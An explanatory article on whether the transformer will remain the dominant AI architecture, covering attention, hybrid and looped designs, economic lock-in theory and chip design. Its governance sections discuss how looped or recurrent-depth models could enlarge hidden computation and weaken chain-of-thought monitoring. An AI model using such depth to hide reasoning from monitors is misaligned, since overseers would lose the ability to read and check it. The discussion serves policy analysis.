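# Will the transformer stay dominant, and what architecture lock-in means for AI governance

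## What a transformer is and what would count as replacing it

The transformer is an architecture for neural networks, the layered mathematical functions that developers fit to data to build AI systems. A network's architecture is the kinds of layers it has and how they connect, as distinct from the data and computing power used to train it. A team at Google introduced the transformer in 2017 for machine translation. Nearly all leading language models in December 2026 descend from it, and the T in GPT stands for "transformer".

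The transformer has been the dominant AI architecture for nine years. Economists call it lock-in when people keep choosing a technology because others chose it before, even if a rival would now be as good or better. Whether the transformer is locked in matters to governments as well as engineers, because several AI rules and safety methods depend on properties of this design.

Before 2017 the standard language network was recurrent, meaning that it processed a sentence word by word and carried a running summary forward. Attention, the operation at the centre of the transformer, began as an add-on to such networks. Quanta Magazine's *Is 'Attention' the Essence of Intelligence?* (2026) traces it to Dzmitry Bahdanau, who was working on English-to-French translation as an intern in a University of Montreal lab in 2014. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) dropped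 the recurrent part and kept the attention. A recurrent layer needs a thousand consecutive steps to process a thousand words, while an attention layer can process them all at once. On English-to-German translation, the paper's larger model scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The best earlier system, a combination of several models, scored 26.36 and used more than three times the training compute.

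### One token's path through the model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the three-token text "The cat slept", the model first looks up each token in a table called the embedding, which holds a learned list of numbers, called a vector, for every token in the vocabulary. The original 2017 transformer had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens and vectors of 512 numbers.

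The vector for "slept" carries nothing yet about the cat. Attention supplies that. Three learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The model compares the query of "slept" with the keys of all tokens so far, and the better the match, the more of that token's value goes into the result. Arola-Fernández, Khadraoui and Arenas (2026), in *Everything in its right place*, write the operation for a single token *i* as:

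$$o_i=\sum_{j\le i}\frac{e^{\,q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{l\le i}e^{\,q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d}}}\;v_j$$

The dot product *q·k* multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and *d* is the number of entries in a query. The exponential and the division by the total, together called softmax, turn the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Dividing by √*d* keeps the scores of long vectors from growing so large that training stalls.

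Suppose *d* is 4 and "slept" has the query (2, 0, 1, 0). With made-up keys and values, the sum runs as follows.

| Token | Key | Dot product with query | Divided by √4 | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (10, 0) |
| cat | (1, 0, 2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (0, 10) |
| slept | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (5, 5) |

The output is 0.09 × (10, 0) + 0.67 × (0, 10) + 0.24 × (5, 5), or about (2.1, 7.9). About two thirds of the weight is on "cat", so the vector for "slept" now carries information about who slept. In a real model, training sets the matrices that produce these numbers.

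Real models run several such operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. The 2017 model had eight. The formula does not account for word order, so designers add position information separately, now mostly by rotating the queries and keys. Because the sum covers only tokens up to *i*, no token receives information from later ones.

A feed-forward layer then processes each token's vector separately. It expands the vector (from 512 numbers to 2,048 in the 2017 model), sets the negative entries to zero and compresses it again. Attention is therefore the only part that moves information between tokens. The part of a network that does this is called the mixer.

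The attention layer and the feed-forward layer each add their output to the vector, and this running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), an early Anthropic study of how transformers work inside, describes the stream as a communication channel between layers. An attention layer and a feed-forward layer together make one block, and a model is a stack of blocks. The 2017 translation system had six in each half, and DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 61.

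After the last block, one more matrix converts the vector for "slept" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, perhaps "on", appends it to the text and runs the model again.

That next run needs the keys and values of "The", "cat" and "slept", which have not changed, so the software keeps them in memory in a store called the KV cache. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Alibaba, identifies two problems that have driven most attempts to redesign attention. The cache grows with every token, and the number of comparisons needed to process a prompt grows with the square of its length. In every head of every layer, three tokens need 6 comparisons, a thousand need 500,500, and a million need about 500 billion.

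### Training, inference and written reasoning

Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers in its matrices. The developer runs text through the network, compares the predicted probabilities with the token that came next, works out how each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. The developer repeats this over an enormous body of text. Inference means using the finished model, with its parameters fixed.

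Computation for both training and inference is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with fractional parts. As a rule of thumb, inference takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about six, because computing the adjustments to the parameters takes roughly twice as much computation as the prediction. The larger 2017 model took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train.

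Training also needs far more memory. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has about 2.8 trillion parameters. *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, a guide to the model's training from the Chinese business site 华尔街见闻, puts the parameters alone at about 5.56 terabytes. The adjustments and intermediate results that a training run must also hold bring the total to tens of terabytes.

Few large models use all their parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feed-forward layer in a block with many alternatives, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters and 256 experts per block, but only nine experts run at a time, so a token passes through just 37 billion parameters, according to Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*. By the rule of thumb, that is about 74 billion FLOP per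 token instead of 1.3 trillion. Kimi K3 activates 16 of its 896 experts, according to Moonshot's launch announcement (Kimi, 2026). A model's total parameter count is therefore a poor guide to how much compute it uses per token.

The stack of blocks also explains why models write out their reasoning. Each token passes through a fixed number of blocks, which limits how many dependent steps the model can take before it must produce a token. A long multiplication may need more steps than that, but the model can write an intermediate result as text, which attention makes available to later tokens. Developers now train reasoning models to write this kind of text, called the chain of thought, at length before answering.

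*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through something readable. According to *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), this depth is proportional to the number of layers in a standard transformer, if written reasoning counts as readable and the vectors inside the network count as unreadable.

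### Four kinds of change

Developers constantly alter the transformer, but most of the changes are small. Raschka, a machine-learning writer, compared OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 with DeepSeek V3 and Meta's Llama 4 and found their structures surprisingly similar. The newer models encode position by rotation, let heads share or compress their keys and values, and use a different function inside the feed-forward layer. These are component changes, since attention remains the mixer in every layer. Sparse attention is also a component change, because it restricts each token to a selected subset of earlier tokens but still applies the formula above to that subset.

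A mixer change replaces some or all attention layers with another mechanism. The usual substitute is linear attention, which folds all earlier tokens into a memory of fixed size. The computation per token then stops growing with the length of the text, but a later token can no longer retrieve an earlier one, such as "cat", as a separate entry. State-space models such as Mamba have a similar trade-off but use different mathematics. A model that combines either method with ordinary attention is a hybrid. One example is Kimi K3, which uses linear attention in 69 of its 93 layers (Raschka, 2026, *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*).

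A depth change alters how much computation happens between one readable output and the next, and the blocks themselves can stay ordinary. A looped transformer, for instance, sends its data through the same layers several times before it produces a token. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly works this way, and the reports alarmed some safety researchers (Kahn 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*).

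Full replacement would mean a leading model whose core is neither attention nor a stack of token-processing blocks. A model can drop attention entirely and still fall short of this. In *Attention Is Not What You Need*, Chong (2025) built small attention-free language models of 13 to 18 million parameters. Their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, was within 10 to 15 percent of that of transformers the same size. But they still pass token vectors through a series of layers, so a giant version would be a mixer change rather than a full replacement. The results are also weak evidence about what would happen at the scale of Kimi K3, which is more than 150,000 times larger.

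| Kind of change | What becomes different | Example in late 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component change | Parts of the block, with attention still the mixer in every layer | GLM-5.3, with sparse attention throughout | Tan and colleagues |
| Mixer change | The mixer, in some or all layers | Kimi K3, with linear attention in three quarters of its layers | Raschka |
| Depth change | The amount of computation between readable outputs | GPT-6 Astra, which reportedly loops its layers | Kahn |
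| Full replacement | The core of the model | None among leading models with published designs | Tan and colleagues |

One model line can go through several of these changes. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, keeps K3's mixer change (69 linear-attention layers) and adds a component change by switching the other 24 layers to sparse attention.

### Is the transformer still dominant?

Whether Kimi K3 is a transformer depends on the definition. Vaswani and colleagues defined the transformer as "based solely on attention mechanisms, dispensing with recurrence and convolutions entirely". K3 doesn't meet that definition because its linear attention carries a running state from token to token, which is recurrence. A looser definition would require a stack of blocks, each with a mixer and a feed-forward layer, that add to a residual stream and end in a prediction of the next token. K3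 easily meets that one. Raschka's notes seem closer to the looser definition, since they present most of K3's novelties as more efficient versions of existing parts.

The number of leading models that count as transformers depends heavily on the definition. Tan and colleagues listed the designs of eleven of the highest-scoring open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download, as of September 22, 2026. If a transformer must use a single type of attention throughout, only two of them qualify, K2-Horizon and GLM-5.3. If it must use attention of some type as the mixer in every layer, six qualify, including those two. The other five are hybrids with linear attention. All eleven qualify if a transformer only needs some way to retrieve individual earlier tokens.

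Trend figures have the same problem. Tan and colleagues classify 17 of 27 model releases in 2026 as hybrid, against none of six in 2022 and 2023. But their count includes models that alternate between attention over nearby tokens and attention over the whole text, which is only a component change. The move away from attention is real but smaller than 17 of 27 suggests. Tan and colleagues also chose their models by hand, and outsiders cannot add the strongest closed models to the count because their architectures are unpublished.

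Recording which kind of change a model's design involves is usually more informative than arguing over whether it is still a transformer, especially in governance, where different measures depend on different properties of the design. Laws with compute thresholds attach duties to models above a certain number of training FLOP, on the assumption that this number tracks capability. Export controls rate chips largely by arithmetic speed, although the KV cache makes memory very important too. Interpretability research reverse-engineers a network's internal computation. Elhage and colleagues did this for attention-only transformers with at most two layers, and found attention heads that could explain how those models learn from examples in their input. A linear-attention layer computes no explicit list of weights over earlier tokens, so methods that start from that list need to be reworked for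 such layers.

Safety monitoring that reads a model's chain of thought depends on a limit to how much hidden computation the model can do, and a loop can raise that limit without changing any block. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has said the company is committed to keeping its models' chain of thought interpretable. If the reports about Astra's loop are right, Astra could still count as a transformer under every definition above.

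## How a technology becomes locked in

The transformer may have stayed on top for nine years because nobody has found anything better, or because so much now depends on it that a better design can't get started. The two situations look the same from the outside. Management researchers have studied how industries settle on one product design and how that affects later innovation. Economists have built models in which an early lead decides the winner, and they have argued for forty years over how often a bad technology wins.

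### Dominant designs

William Abernathy and James Utterback set out the basic pattern in 1978. In a young industry, producers compete over what the product should be, and most innovation goes into the product. Clark (1985), in *Interaction of design hierarchies*, describes this early "fluid" stage, in which nobody has settled what good performance means, producers offer many different designs, and their factories have to stay flexible because the product keeps changing. Eventually one design, called the dominant design, wins general acceptance. Producers can then standardise and make far more units, so they compete increasingly on cost, and innovation shifts from the product to the process of making it.

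The car is a standard example of lock-in. *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) recounts that early cars had gasoline, electric or steam engines and steering wheels or tillers. Once the industry had accepted the gasoline engine, connected to the wheels through a transmission, engineers stopped reconsidering that choice with each new model. They learned a great deal about gasoline engines and little more about steam or electric ones. This difference in learning can entrench a design by itself, because the alternatives stop improving. Language models have followed a similar course since 2017. Developers still modify the parts of the transformer block, but much of their effort goes into training the same basic architecture with more data and computing power.

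*Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Designs* (Anderson and Tushman, 1990) describes a cycle of technological change in the cement, glass and minicomputer industries. A breakthrough starts a period in which many variants compete. A dominant design ends that period, and small improvements follow until the next breakthrough. Where patents were not a significant factor, the industry generally converged on a single standard. The original version of a breakthrough never became the dominant design. The transformer fits this pattern, since the 2017 model was a translation system with separate encoder and decoder stacks, and most later language models use a single stack. The dominant design also lagged behind the best technology of its day. This is a reason not to treat dominance as proof of quality, although three industries, two of them making bulk materials, are weak evidence about AI.

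Henderson and Clark studied innovations that look minor but ruin established firms. They separated a product's core concepts, such as using an electric motor to turn a fan, from its architecture, the way its parts link together. (For neural networks, "architecture" usually covers both.) An innovation can change either one, both or neither. The last column of the table applies this scheme to the four kinds of change to a transformer.

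| Type of innovation | Core concepts | Links between parts | Example | Closest change to a transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental | Kept | Kept | A ceiling fan with better blades | Component change |
| Modular | Replaced | Kept | A digital telephone dial in place of an analogue one | Mixer change |
| Architectural | Kept | Changed | A portable fan in place of a ceiling fan | Depth change |
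| Radical | Replaced | Changed | Central air conditioning in place of fans | Full replacement |

Henderson and Clark stress that these categories are matters of degree, and a real model can combine several. Their main claim is about architectural innovation. A firm stores its knowledge of how parts fit together in habits, such as which teams talk to each other, which information engineers ignore, and which solutions they try first. A radical innovation makes it obvious that this knowledge is out of date, but an architectural one uses familiar parts, so the firm thinks it understands the new product and keeps asking the old questions.

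Henderson and Clark tested the idea on makers of photolithographic aligners, the machines that position and project circuit patterns onto silicon, and interviewed more than a hundred people. The industry went through four waves of architectural innovation, and a new entrant took the lead each time. This is strong evidence for one industry, but they chose that industry partly because it offered several examples of the effect. If the idea also applies to AI, a looped transformer is easier to misjudge than a wholly new kind of network, because engineers and safety researchers already know every block in it.

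### Arthur's model of competing technologies

Dominant designs often emerge because a technology becomes more valuable as more people use it, a property economists call increasing returns. Users gain experience, suppliers improve the product, and compatible equipment becomes easier to find. The economist W. Brian Arthur showed that, under increasing returns, historical events can lock in one of several competing technologies. He set out the full model in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, and published the argument in 1989 as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. The 1989 paper has more than 13,000 citations, according to Page's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*.

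Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Adopters arrive one at a time, as their old equipment wears out. Half are R-types, who naturally prefer A, and half are S-types, who naturally prefer B. They arrive in random order. Each adopter compares the two payoffs at that moment, picks the higher and keeps that technology for good. The payoffs are:

| Adopter | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
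|---|---|---|
| R-type | $a_R + r\,n_A$ | $b_R + r\,n_B$ |
| S-type | $a_S + s\,n_A$ | $b_S + s\,n_B$ |

Here $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of past adopters, and *r* and *s* are the benefit that each past adopter adds. The other terms are fixed and express natural preference, so $a_R$ is larger than $b_R$, and $b_S$ is larger than $a_S$. An S-type gives up B when the payoff from A becomes larger, which happens when:

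$$n_A-n_B>\frac{b_S-a_S}{s}$$

The left side is A's lead in adopters. The right side is the strength of the S-type's preference divided by the return per adopter. With a preference gap of 10 and a return of 0.5 per adopter, S-types switch once A's lead passes 10 ÷ 0.5 = 20. Suppose an S-type starts with a payoff of 10 from A and 20 from B:

| Adopters of A | Adopters of B | A's lead | S-type's payoff from A | S-type's payoff from B | S-type's choice |
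|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 | B |
| 40 | 30 | 10 | 30 | 35 | B |
| 50 | 30 | 20 | 35 | 35 | Either |
| 51 | 30 | 21 | 35.5 | 35 | A |
| 101 | 30 | 71 | 60.5 | 35 | A |

Once A's lead reaches 21, S-types choose A as R-types already did. Every new adopter then widens the lead, and B never gets another. To bring S-types back to B at the last row of the table, a government would have to pay each of them more than 25.5, and that amount would rise by 0.5 with every further adopter. Arthur therefore argues that a subsidy should come before the market tips.

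If R-types feel equally strongly about A, the market locks in to B once B leads by more than 20 adopters. Between those two limits, the lead goes up or down by one with each arrival, like a running count of heads minus tails. It eventually crosses one of them, after about 440 adopters on average. Doubling the return per adopter to 1 would halve the limits to 10 and cut the average wait to about 120 adopters, so lock-in comes much sooner when each adopter helps the next one more.

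An observer who knew every payoff could work out the odds but could not predict the winner, because the outcome depends on who happens to arrive early. If the R-types' preference gap were 30 instead of 10, B would need a lead of more than 60 to win them over, while A would still need only 20, and A would win about three times in four. These odds depend on how strongly each group prefers its favorite, which has little to do with the technologies' long-run merits. With constant or falling returns, the effects of early accidents fade, and in this symmetrical model the two technologies end up with equal shares of the market.

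The model assumes that adopters can't wait for a payoff to improve, and that their payoffs depend on past adopters but not future ones, so expectations play no part. It also assumes that nobody owns either technology, so no firm can cut its price to win early customers, and that returns keep growing without limit. Arthur found that the result still holds with more than two technologies or with unequal numbers of each type of adopter. But if the gains from experience run out, both technologies can stay in the market. Adopters who look ahead would probably make lock-in worse, since a technology can win because people expect it to.

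The assumption that nobody owns the technologies fits the transformer fairly well, because Google published the design and rival laboratories build on it freely. The assumption that adoption is permanent fits badly, because a laboratory chooses its architecture again each time it trains a new model from scratch. The assumption that adopters must choose one technology or the other fits worst. Moonshot adopted linear attention in Kimi K3 without giving up ordinary attention. A technology that can be introduced a few layers at a time doesn't need to overcome the incumbent's whole lead at once.

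### The QWERTY dispute

The typewriter keyboard is the most famous alleged case of lock-in preserving a clearly worse technology. David (1985) tells its history in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of his typewriter to stop its typebars from jamming, and Remington began manufacturing the machine in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival makers soon offered machines that had no typebars to jam. Some of them used the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of these machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

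David's explanation begins with touch typing, which appeared late in the 1880s and used Remington's QWERTY layout from the start. Each office that bought a QWERTY machine made QWERTY training more valuable to typists, and each newly trained typist made QWERTY machines cheaper for offices to use. Typists found it hard to retrain, while manufacturers could rearrange keys cheaply, so the manufacturers adapted to the typists and QWERTY became the standard.

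David went further and said that the industry had settled on "the wrong system". August Dvorak patented a rival layout in the 1930s, and US Navy experiments in the 1940s reportedly found that its extra speed repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days. If so, typists and employers had passed up an easy gain for decades.

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis found almost no evidence that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They had tracked down the Navy report, and they described its flaws in *Typing Errors* (1996), an article in Reason. Fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak went from 32 to 56 words per minute, a gain of 75 percent. Eighteen others retrained on QWERTY gained 28 percent from a starting speed of 29. But the report measured the Dvorak group's gain from its first test to its last, and the QWERTY group's gain from the average of its first four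 tests to the average of its last four. By Liebowitz and Margolis's calculation, averaging the first four tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half, so the real gain may have been around 50 percent. It is also unclear how the Navy picked either group. According to a later researcher, the experiment was run by Dvorak himself, who owned the patent on the keyboard.

A later trial also went against Dvorak. The General Services Administration, which buys equipment for US federal agencies, announced the test in January 1956 and decided within months to keep QWERTY (Library of Congress, 2023). Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, goes further than Liebowitz and Margolis and argues that QWERTY and its national variants, such as the French AZERTY, were efficient answers to their users' technical problems and needs.

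The critics have the better argument about the quality of the layouts. If a new layout had recovered the cost of retraining in ten days, at least some large employers would probably have tried it, and the only study that supports the ten-day figure is badly flawed. David's explanation of why QWERTY persisted is more convincing, because the same reasons would have kept people using a keyboard that was merely adequate. His evidence shows that a standard can be very hard to leave, but not whether switching would have been worth the trouble.

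### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis later turned this distinction into a general classification of what economists call path dependence, where an outcome depends on earlier choices and not only on present conditions. Their *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) divides path dependence into three degrees, according to whether the earlier choice did any harm and whether anyone could have avoided it.

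| Degree | Meaning | What it would mean for the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| First | Early choices shaped the outcome, but the outcome is as good as any other | Another design could have won in 2017, but AI would be no better for it |
| Second | Another path would have been better, but nobody could have known this at the time | A neglected design would now be ahead if it had received the same investment |
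| Third | Someone knew, or knows now, of a better path worth more than the cost of taking it, and people still don't take it | A better design is known and would repay the cost of switching, but laboratories stay with the transformer |

Only third-degree path dependence is a failure that better decisions could have prevented. Liebowitz and Margolis think it is rare because it requires that someone know the market is making a mistake and that nobody manage to profit by correcting it. They illustrate this with one of Arthur's own examples. The first adopter gets a payoff of 10 from technology A and 4 from B, and so chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the next adopter. B's payoff would rise faster and overtake A's after about thirty adopters, but nobody ever adopts B. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that if people know these payoffs, an owner of B could profit by paying early adopters to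 choose it and recovering the money from later ones.

Their historical case is home video. Sony's Betamax had been on sale in the United States for about two years when VHS arrived in 1977, and by Arthur's logic that lead should have been hard to overcome. But VHS tapes ran longer, and by the middle of 1979 VHS was outselling Betamax by more than two to one.

Liebowitz and Margolis's conclusion follows partly from their definitions. If coordinating everybody's move to a better technology would cost more than the move is worth, they count the coordination as a switching cost and conclude that staying put is efficient. Many situations that most people would call lock-in therefore don't qualify as third-degree path dependence. Their remedy also depends on someone owning the better technology, as Sony and its rivals owned their formats. No company owned the general idea of a better keyboard layout,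 and a published mixer such as linear attention has no single owner who could pay for its adoption.

### Locked in, or best so far

Third-degree path dependence looks unlikely for the transformer where the company that switches gets the gains. A laboratory with a cheaper or more capable design doesn't need an owner's subsidy or anyone else's agreement, because it can train the model itself and sell the result. Moonshot did this with K3, one of several hybrids among the leading open-weight models. Before K3's release, Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues (2025) reviewed the alternatives in *Challenging Quadratic Attention* and thought a challenge to the pure-attention transformer was possible, particularly in specialised uses and on small devices. The change reached large general-purpose models sooner than their review suggested. Developers evidently do abandon parts of the standard design when they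 see a gain.

Second-degree path dependence, in which some other design would be ahead today if it had received nine years of investment, is harder to rule out. Arthur similarly suggested that steam cars might have matched gasoline cars with equal development, citing engineering studies from the 1970s. Liebowitz and Margolis call such claims hypothetical, because nobody can know what a different history of research would have produced. The same problem applies to neural networks. Chips and software have developed alongside the transformer, so even a fair comparison today favours the design they suit. Researchers call this the "hardware lottery".

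Resistance to a new design also depends on what is changing. *The inertia of dominant designs in technological innovation* (Brem and Nylund, 2024) uses the term "standard inertia" for whatever holds back a new standard, including past investment in knowledge, skills, reputation and legitimacy. Dominant designs often contain other dominant designs, so a new one may threaten a whole network of companies and products and meet resistance at every level. Brem and Nylund also suggest that shared platforms could help a new design by allowing forms of interaction that break the old pattern.

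This helps to explain why mixers have changed while the rest of the design has not. A linear-attention layer receives a vector for each token and returns one, as ordinary attention does, so the feed-forward layers, the prediction of the next token and the products built on top can stay as they are. A model that didn't work through a stack of blocks, or didn't produce text token by token, would disrupt many more of these levels at once. Arthur's model therefore fits full replacement better than a mixer change. A wholly new design would have to overcome the transformer's accumulated lead in one step, and people would gain the experience needed to improve the new design only after adopting it.

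Laboratories also have little reason to correct a mistake when the harm falls on other people. Liebowitz and Margolis define third-degree path dependence by total benefits to society, and their argument that it is rare relies on someone being able to collect those benefits. If a design made models easier to inspect or monitor but slightly more expensive to run, the public would gain much of the safety benefit while the laboratory paid the cost. The design could therefore lose even if everybody knew it was better overall. The same reasoning applies to a laboratory that gives up a readable design for a more capable one. Liebowitz and Margolis's argument therefore gives no reason to expect competition between laboratories to correct an unsafe mixer, even though it can correct an inefficient one.

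## How chips and neural network designs shape each other

The hardware lottery is one part of a loop between chips and neural networks. Chip companies design processors for the networks their customers already run. Networks that suit those processors become cheap to train and use, so researchers tend to choose them, and chip companies design their next processors around those networks. If the loop is strong, a rival to the transformer has to overcome nine years of chip design and research.

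### Hooker's hardware lottery

Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) is named for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Its main example is the neural network. By the end of the 1980s researchers had the basic training method still used today and layered networks that could recognise images. But most computers ran on CPUs, general-purpose processors that work through instructions largely one after another, and neural networks ran slowly on them. GPUs, which chip companies developed to draw video-game graphics, perform many simple calculations at once. In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

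This is strong evidence, because the hardware changed much more than the ideas did. Hooker's example of capsule networks, a 2017 design for recognising objects from different angles, is weaker. They use operations that run reasonably well on CPUs and very badly on GPUs, which explains why few people worked on them but doesn't show that they would have beaten ordinary networks on chips that suited them. Nobody has tested this at scale.

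*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) defends a more modest version of the idea, in which hardware decided which designs became cheap and convenient enough to dominate research. On this view, the transformer's success doesn't prove that the alternatives were better or that the transformer had no merit. A design that trains efficiently attracts more benchmarks, better tools and more money, and after some years its lead can look inevitable. This version is easier to defend because it doesn't require guessing which design would have won otherwise.

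Hooker also predicted that the next few generations of chips would probably support storing parameters at very low precision and deleting individual parameters, two ways of compressing networks that the hardware of 2020 handled badly. Chips now support low precision, but mainstream GPUs speed up only certain regular patterns of deletion. Chip companies adopted the technique that kept large, regular blocks of arithmetic intact, as we would expect from the loop.

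### Why attention suited GPUs

Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022, has 528 units for multiplying matrices. Each can do 512 multiply-and-add operations on 16-bit numbers per clock cycle, for a total of about 270,000. The chip reaches its rated speed only if software keeps all of these circuits busy.

Take an old-style recurrent network whose running summary is a list of 512 numbers. Updating the summary for one word means multiplying it by a 512 × 512 matrix, which takes about 262,000 multiply-adds, roughly one tick's work for the H100. The next word's update can't begin until the result has passed through the chip's circuits and memory, which takes many more ticks, and most of the chip sits idle in the meantime. Engineers can fill the gap by processing many texts side by side, but each text takes up memory, so only a few long texts fit at once. "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced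 the transformer, gives this as a main reason for dropping recurrence.

During training, an attention layer can process all the tokens in a sequence in parallel rather than one after another. Given a thousand tokens, the chip can multiply all thousand vectors by the query matrix in one operation, and do the same for keys and values. Comparing every query with every key is one more matrix multiplication, and the feed-forward layers are matrix multiplications too. A chip that is good at matrix multiplication is therefore good at nearly everything in a transformer.

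The advantage applies to training and to processing a prompt, when all the tokens are known in advance. It mostly disappears when the model is generating text, because a transformer also produces its output one token at a time.

### The roofline calculation

Engineers use a simple formula, the roofline model, to estimate how fast a chip can run a given task. The chip has to do the arithmetic, and it has to move data between its memory and its arithmetic circuits. It can do both at once, so the slower of the two sets the pace:

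$$\text{run time}=\max\left(\frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak speed}},\ \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{memory bandwidth}}\right)$$

A task is compute-bound if the first term is larger and memory-bound if the second is. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GPU with 192 gigabytes of memory and 8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Etched, a startup that designs AI chips, said in June 2024 that each of the GPU's two halves peaks at 1,250 trillion FLOP per second using 16-bit numbers. That makes 2,500 trillion for the whole GPU.

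Suppose this GPU runs Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 140 gigabytes. Each token needs about 140 billion FLOP, at two FLOP per parameter. The KV cache for a conversation of 2,048 tokens takes up about 0.67 gigabytes.

| Task | Arithmetic time | Memory time | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a 2,048-token prompt | 115 ms | 17.5 ms | Compute |
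| Write one token for one user | 0.06 ms | 17.6 ms | Memory |
| Write one token for each of 64 users | 3.6 ms | 22.9 ms | Memory |

In the second row, the arithmetic circuits are busy about 0.3 percent of the time. The GPU has to fetch all 140 gigabytes of parameters for each token, so it produces about 57 tokens per second. Serving 64 users together raises the total to about 2,800 tokens per second, because each pass over the parameters produces a token for every user, but memory is still the limit.

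Etched argued in 2024 that memory does not limit modern language models in practice, but its example assumes sixteen tokens of input for each token of output. The example combines one user's 2,048-token prompt with single output tokens for 127 other users, which takes about 304 trillion FLOP and moves a little over 200 gigabytes of data. On Blackwell's figures, the arithmetic takes about 122 milliseconds and the memory traffic less than 30, so arithmetic is the limit. (The workload would need two GPUs to fit, which halves both times.) Reasoning models write long chains of thought, which raises the share of output. Coding agents send the same long prompt again and again, and the server can reuse its KV cache instead of recomputing it. Kimi reports that more than 90 percent of input to its official service in coding work comes from such a cache. Both patterns shift work from the first row of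 the table to the other two.

The imbalance is worse in newer chips. According to Etched, the H200, the GPU before Blackwell, has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second. Its memory bandwidth is 4.8 terabytes per second, so it can do about 206 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. Blackwell can do about 312. Engineers call this widening gap the memory wall.

The same calculation gives a reason to move away from ordinary attention. If Llama's KV cache grew at the same rate up to a million tokens, it would reach 328 gigabytes for a single user. That is more than a Blackwell GPU can hold, and reading it would take 41 milliseconds per token, over twice as long as reading the parameters. Linear attention avoids this growth. Attention suited GPUs better than recurrence did in 2017 because training needed parallel arithmetic, but for long conversations in 2026, mixers that move less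 data suit them better.

### What chip companies are building

Lower precision is the most direct response to the memory wall. A number stored in four bits can take only 16 different values, but it needs a quarter of the memory of a 16-bit number and much simpler circuits. Storing Llama's parameters this way would cut them from 140 gigabytes to 35, and the time to write one token for one user from 17.6 milliseconds to about 4.5. Blackwell's matrix units handle 4-bit numbers directly. Moonshot built Kimi K3 for low precision by simulating 4-bit parameters and 8-bit intermediate results during the later stages of training, so that the model learned to tolerate the rounding. Moonshot says it chose these formats for broad hardware compatibility. Chips and models influenced each other in this case, since developers had shown that networks still work at low precision, Nvidia built circuits for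 it, and Moonshot then trained a model to fit the circuits.

Chip companies are also linking more GPUs into one machine. Even at four bits per parameter, K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes, so holding it requires at least eight Blackwell GPUs. Kimi recommends 64 or more linked accelerators, because bigger groups with fast connections run the model more efficiently. A token may need experts on several GPUs, so data has to travel between them. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 links 72 Blackwell GPUs in one rack, with connections that carry 1.8 terabytes per second per GPU. AMD's Helios rack also links 72, according to AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026). These racks suit very large mixture-of-experts models, whatever mixer those models use.

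Specialised chips are a stronger test of lock-in because their makers bet money on one kind of network. In 2024, Etched planned a chip called Sohu that would run only transformers, and wrote that if state-space models or another new architecture replaced them, "our chips will be useless." By its estimate, only 3.3 percent of the H100's 80 billion transistors multiply matrices, and a chip that gave up the flexibility to run other networks could fit far more arithmetic units. Etched also argued that when running models costs $10 billion, a 1 percent saving would pay for a custom chip. It expected such chips to shut out rival architectures, since a new architecture running on GPUs would have to beat transformers running on Sohu.

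The transistor count is weaker evidence than Etched suggested. Many of the other 96.7 percent of transistors store data and move it around the chip, which a transformer also needs, and extra arithmetic capacity doesn't speed up a task limited by memory speed.

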